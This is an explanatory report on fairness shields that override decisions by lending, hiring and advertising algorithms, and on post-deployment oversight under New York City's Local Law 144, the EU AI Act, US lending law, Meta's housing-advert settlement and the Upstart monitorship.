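An enforcer, or shield, is a program that changes some of an agent's decisions to keep a fairness measure within a set range. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that meets a limit at the end of a fixed period with the lowest expected penalty for intervening. The program assigns no penalty to a final tally within the limit and an infinite penalty to one outside it, then works backwards to calculate the expected penalty at every earlier tally. For each applicant, it accepts or reverses the agent's decision, whichever has the lower expected penalty.

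Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups may differ by at most 10 points after 100 decisions. With one applicant left, it has approved 25 of 50 people in group A and 19 of 49 in group B. The last applicant is from group B, and the agent recommends refusal. Refusal would leave rates of 50% and 38%, so the shield approves the loan and the gap is exactly 10 points. The applicant gets the loan partly because of their place in the queue, and an identical person earlier in the period might have been refused.

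In tests on four standard datasets, models without a shield broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while models with a shield never broke it. At a limit of 10 points, the loss of accuracy was under 9% for demographic parity but reached about 60% in some tests of equal opportunity. The equal-opportunity version also requires the true outcome after every decision, including refusals.

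When the limit applies again after every period, a shield can either ignore past decisions or count them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which a lender approves 50% of group A and 35% of group B in the first 1,000 decisions. A shield that counts those decisions could allow rates of 50% and 72% in the next 1,000, which would nearly equalise the totals if the groups are the same size. The people who benefit in the second period may not be those who lost out in the first. The limit may also be impossible to meet when a group is small. If only five people from group B apply, each decision changes the group's approval rate by 20 percentage points.

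These shields can switch abruptly from doing nothing to overriding every decision of one kind. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes random overrides that become more frequent as the imbalance grows. Suppose a website should show two companies' adverts equally often, and company A's share so far is $\mu$. When A is ahead, the shield might replace each of A's adverts with probability $4(\mu-0.5)^2$, which is 4% at a share of 60% and 16% at 70%.

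A gentle shield may not be enough. If the website's algorithm picks company A 70% of the time, this shield will override about 6% of decisions, and A's share will settle at 64%. A steeper function would bring the share closer to 50% but override more decisions. Cano and colleagues show how to find the least intrusive function that meets both a short-term and a long-term target. Their guarantees are weaker when the algorithm's own probabilities change over time, as they do for an agent that keeps learning.

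Enforcement can guarantee a long-run result that no monitor could predict. For a single running average, the 2025 paper on runtime fairness gives a rule that works for any agent, which is to approve the next case if the average is at or below the target and refuse it otherwise. But this rule ignores the agent's judgement, so it would be useless in lending.

A shield also controls only the measure its designers chose. The 2024 shields assume that decisions do not change the mix of future applicants, although their designers suggest the method could be extended. In one version of the earlier outcome-curve example, demographic parity led to so many bad loans in the disadvantaged group that its average credit score fell. A shield that enforced demographic parity there would keep approval rates equal without preventing that fall.

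## What regulators and auditors check after deployment

Monitoring requires somebody who can see an agent's decisions and has a reason to check them. Laws, court settlements and private agreements determine who that is. The table compares five arrangements that cover hiring, lending or advertising.

| Arrangement | What the overseer observes | How often | Who sees the underlying data |
|---|---|---|---|
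| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex and race | Once a year | An auditor hired by the employer or the tool's vendor |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Logs and performance data | Throughout the system's life, with no set reporting interval | The developer and user, and authorities on request |
| US fair-lending law | Applications and loan files | When an examiner or plaintiff acts | Examiners, or the parties to a lawsuit |
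| Meta's housing settlement, 2022–2026 | Each advert's audience by sex and estimated race | Every four months | Meta, while an outside reviewer saw totals for each advert |
| Upstart monitorship, 2020–2024 | Approvals, prices and the lending model | Four public reports | An independent monitor |

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool (N'dure, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). The city has enforced the law since July 2023, and fines start at \$500.

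The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

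The impact ratio measures demographic parity, so the next audit could reveal that a hiring agent had stopped selecting a group after a few bad hires. The published summary also gives the number of applicants in each group. A reader who compared several years' summaries might notice that one group was applying less, but the law does not require this comparison.

An agent that updates every week can change about 50 times between annual audits. Audits can also miss bias when they combine data, since several employers that use the same tool may rely on one audit of their pooled records. Suppose that two employers each have 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. One selects 30% of A and 10% of B, and the other does the reverse. Each employer's impact ratio is 0.33, but the pooled ratio is 1, which indicates equal selection rates. In the hiring game with invented groups, separate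 runs of the same language model often developed opposite biases like these.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

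New York City has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) describes a later state audit that criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops directly. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any such loops with suitable measures. High-risk uses include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

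The wording fits the ML model loop, in which a lender retrains its model on the repayments of people it chose to approve. It fits other loops less well. For example, the sentence about feedback loops does not apply to a credit model that never learns, even though such a model can still approve loans that damage borrowers' credit scores. The Act's general duty to manage risks to fundamental rights might cover that harm, but an overseer would have to argue that it does. The wording also leaves unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it offline each month and releases the result as a new version.

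For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 lets the developer describe planned changes in the initial assessment, and changes within that plan do not trigger a new one. This resembles Ajarra and Basu's method of auditing a set of possible updates in advance, and it has the same weakness if the agent changes the population the assessment relied on.

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to check whether it still complies. It does not prescribe a fairness measure or a test for feedback. A developer could rely on monthly approval rates, which would show whether a group was being excluded but not how loans later affected credit scores.

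The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, although banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law. Six months may be too short for an employer to find out how its hires turned out, and the logs of those hiring decisions could be deleted before an auditor arrives.

None of these duties yet has practical force for hiring or lending. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, that law moved the start of the main high-risk requirements, including Article 15, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates* (2026) gives the date for AI built into regulated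 products as 2 August 2028.

Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed. Developers therefore appear to have nothing to monitor under Article 72 until those rules apply. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was meant partly to give companies time to get the necessary standards and guidelines.

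### US lending law without the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. For decades, regulators also applied an "effects test", known as disparate-impact liability, to lending rules that did not mention those characteristics. If such a rule excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, the lender had to show that the rule met a legitimate business need. Even then, the lender could be liable if a less discriminatory rule would have met that need reasonably well.

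The effects test could have covered the hypothetical lender that stopped lending in group B's postcode without using group membership. An examiner could have started from the resulting gap in approval rates and asked whether the lender had a better alternative. Without the test, the examiner needs evidence that the lender intended to discriminate, for example by using postcode as a stand-in for race.

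On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on 21 July. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau reasoned that discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic does not refer to an action's effects.

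Some disparate-impact liability remains in American lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation. The Supreme Court also recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages but not personal loans.

The new rule also substantially narrows Regulation B's ban on discouraging prospective applicants, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). That ban is relevant to the sampling loop, in which people from a frequently refused group stop applying.

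An examiner with several years of applications and loan files could compare approval rates before and after each model update and see whether a group was applying less. But fair-lending law sets no schedule that guarantees such a review, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the administration has also curbed fair-lending supervision and enforcement. Delayed impact is harder to address even with good records, because the law concerns how a lender treats applicants, not how an approved loan later affects their credit scores.

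### Meta's housing adverts

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) measures a disparity and corrects it while the agent runs. Meta built it under a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, which had alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms showed housing adverts to audiences whose sex and race differed from those of the people the advertiser had targeted. Meta also paid \$115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*.

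Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system works. VRS first estimates what each group's share of an advert's impressions should be. (An impression is one showing of an advert to one person.) It takes the people who fit the advertiser's criteria and calculates each group's share of all the adverts they saw on Meta in the past 30 days. If $e_g$ is that share and $d_g$ is the group's share of the impressions of the housing advert, then

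$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g-d_g|$$

If women should receive 50% of an advert's impressions but receive 62%, the variance is 12%, which is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men.

VRS corrects the gap by changing bids. Each time Meta can show someone an advert, it runs an auction in which an advert's value is the bid times the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a quality score. Suppose a housing advert has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.10, and Meta estimates a 3% chance that a woman will click and a 2% chance that a man will. The advert's value is 0.40 for the woman and 0.30 for the man, so against a rival advert worth 0.35 in both auctions, it wins only the woman's. Raising the bid for the man by 30% lifts the advert's value to 0.36, and it wins his auction too. In practice, VRS does not receive each viewer's sex or race. A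 model trained on past data raises or lowers the bid based on the latest variance and a summary of the viewer.

The settlement set targets for the share of housing adverts that had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. The table gives the targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions and the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Measure | Target | Result |
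|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta improved on both measures from an earlier period, apparently the last four months of 2023, for which Guidehouse had verified race results of 81.3% and 58.8%.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the settlement's outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each advert and got exactly the same figures. This rules out arithmetic errors but provides little independent evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse had no data on individual viewers, so it tested Meta's methods on synthetic data.

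Those tests showed that technical choices affect the results. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes and assigns a person to a group if the probability is at least 50%. When Guidehouse used 60% instead, the share of synthetic adverts within the 10% limit rose from 78.6% to 80.5%. That increase of about 2 percentage points is more than half the margin by which Meta beat its target for real adverts.

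Imana and colleagues tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) from outside the company by buying adverts. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, and in each pair only one advert carried the housing label that switches VRS on. The adverts were for other things, such as golf and hair products, because Meta requires housing adverts to carry the label. In all 18 pairs used to measure racial variance, it exceeded 10% without VRS and was below 10% with it.

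This comparison makes VRS look somewhat better than it should, because the researchers estimated the correct shares by averaging the results of adverts that ran with VRS. But the change in the audience is clear without that estimate. Black people received 60% to 65% of a hair-product advert's impressions without VRS and 43% to 44% with it.

VRS also reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.0%. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, both groups being compared saw less of it. The settlement's measure does not detect this loss because it depends only on each group's share. It also counts impressions instead of people, so showing an advert once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality.

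The targets also allowed selective compliance, since up to 19% of adverts with more than 1,000 impressions could exceed the 10% limit for race. In a sample of 32,867 American political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues raise this possibility but do not accuse Meta of doing it.

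VRS can detect a skew that the delivery algorithm learns from people's clicks, and in the paired tests it began correcting within a few hours. It cannot detect that a group is gradually leaving the platform. If women saw fewer adverts of every kind because they were spending less time on Facebook, the share that VRS treats as correct for them might fall from 50% to 40%. A housing advert that gave women 40% of its impressions would then have zero variance. VRS also doesn't measure who eventually got a home.

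Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. In May 2026, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* still barred housing advertisers from selecting people by sex or postcode. A month after the oversight was due to end, Farah and Jain (2026) announced in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* that new housing campaigns with default or relaxed audience settings would use Meta's automated audience selection unless the advertiser opted out.

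Neither document mentions VRS, so they don't show whether Meta still uses it or at what strength. Test results for job and credit adverts, where Meta applied VRS voluntarily, give some reason for concern. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as a job or credit advert, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black, much closer to the result without VRS. Other researchers could repeat those tests now with only an ordinary advertiser's account.

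### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, which provides lending software to banks, told the CFPB that every loan made through its platform trained its model (Upstart, 2020). The model is therefore a real example of an agent that learns from the people it selects. Civil rights and consumer groups feared that its use of applicants' education could disadvantage groups such as students from historically Black colleges. In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) and the Student Borrower Protection Center to let an independent monitor test the model.

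The monitor, a civil rights law firm called Relman Colfax, tested whether the model produced worse results for any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model could predict about as well. In November 2021, the firm reported significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white applicants. The comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, so it did not by itself show a legal violation, but it triggered a search for an alternative model.

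By September 2022, the monitor had identified what would probably have been a viable alternative to Upstart's model. But the analysis took months, and Upstart had updated the model before it was finished, so the monitor could not recommend adopting that alternative. It instead recommended that Upstart run the same search on its current model and every future update.

The final report, in March 2024, found no disparities in pricing and no evidence that the model's variables acted as close proxies for protected groups. It again found approval disparities for Black applicants, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) explained after the second report that such proxy tests cannot rule out that a combination of variables acts as a proxy.

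Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected a less discriminatory model the monitor proposed, arguing that it would reduce predictive accuracy too much. Upstart offered its own alternative, but says the monitor did not validate it.

The dispute was partly about what counts as equal performance. Suppose the existing model scores 80.0 on an accuracy measure and the fairer one 79.6, each with a margin of error of 1 point. A lender that insists on an equal score will reject the fairer model. Relman Colfax favoured taking the uncertainty into account, in which case a difference that small might not matter. Upstart could reply that even a slight loss of accuracy is expensive across many loans, and that a wide margin of error does not show that two models are equally good.

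Selective labels make this disagreement harder to resolve. Unless Upstart approves some applicants at random, it has no repayment records for the additional people a fairer model would approve.

Repeated reviews showed that an approval gap persisted across versions of the model, but they could not show by themselves that Upstart's earlier lending had caused it. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reports that Upstart blamed the disparities on decades of racial inequities, including in credit scores. The monitor would have needed a holdout group to distinguish that explanation from a feedback loop.

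### Cost, privacy and liability

The first argument against heavier duties is their cost. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) lists lower compliance and litigation risk for lenders as a possible benefit of the new rule. VRS passed costs on to advertisers, and some people saw fewer adverts for useful opportunities as a result.

The cost of oversight depends heavily on its design. Imana and colleagues split an advertiser's budget equally among four groups and ran a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of tests, every group saw more of the advert than under VRS for the same total budget. Keeping a running count of approvals by group also costs little once a lender has the data. Following borrowers for years and approving loans at random cost far more, so a regulator could require them only of large lenders or in cases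 where cheaper monitoring has found a possible problem.

Privacy is a harder objection, because an overseer cannot compare groups without some information about who belongs to them. Regulation B generally prevents American lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications. Detecting delayed impact is more intrusive than a one-shot audit, since it requires linking each person's records over several years.

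Meta estimated race, added random noise to the totals and withheld individual records from the reviewer. This protected users but left the reviewer dependent on Meta's figures. Imana and colleagues suggest giving auditors privacy-preserving access to internal data, so they can run their own checks without receiving a list of people's characteristics. In Europe, the 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

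Exploration creates legal risks beyond the unequal treatment of similar applicants. A lender that directs random approvals to applicants of a particular race may be accused of intentional discrimination. Special-purpose credit programmes gave American lenders a partial solution by letting them design loans for underserved groups. The National Consumer Law Center says the new Regulation B practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

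A lender can avoid using race by exploring wherever its model is uncertain, as Lee and colleagues propose. Regulators could also agree in advance not to penalise a carefully limited trial, on the model of the EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes. Companies that follow an agreed sandbox testing plan in good faith are exempt from fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause to other people. For a lending trial, the plan would also have to set out who pays if someone given a loan for the experiment defaults.
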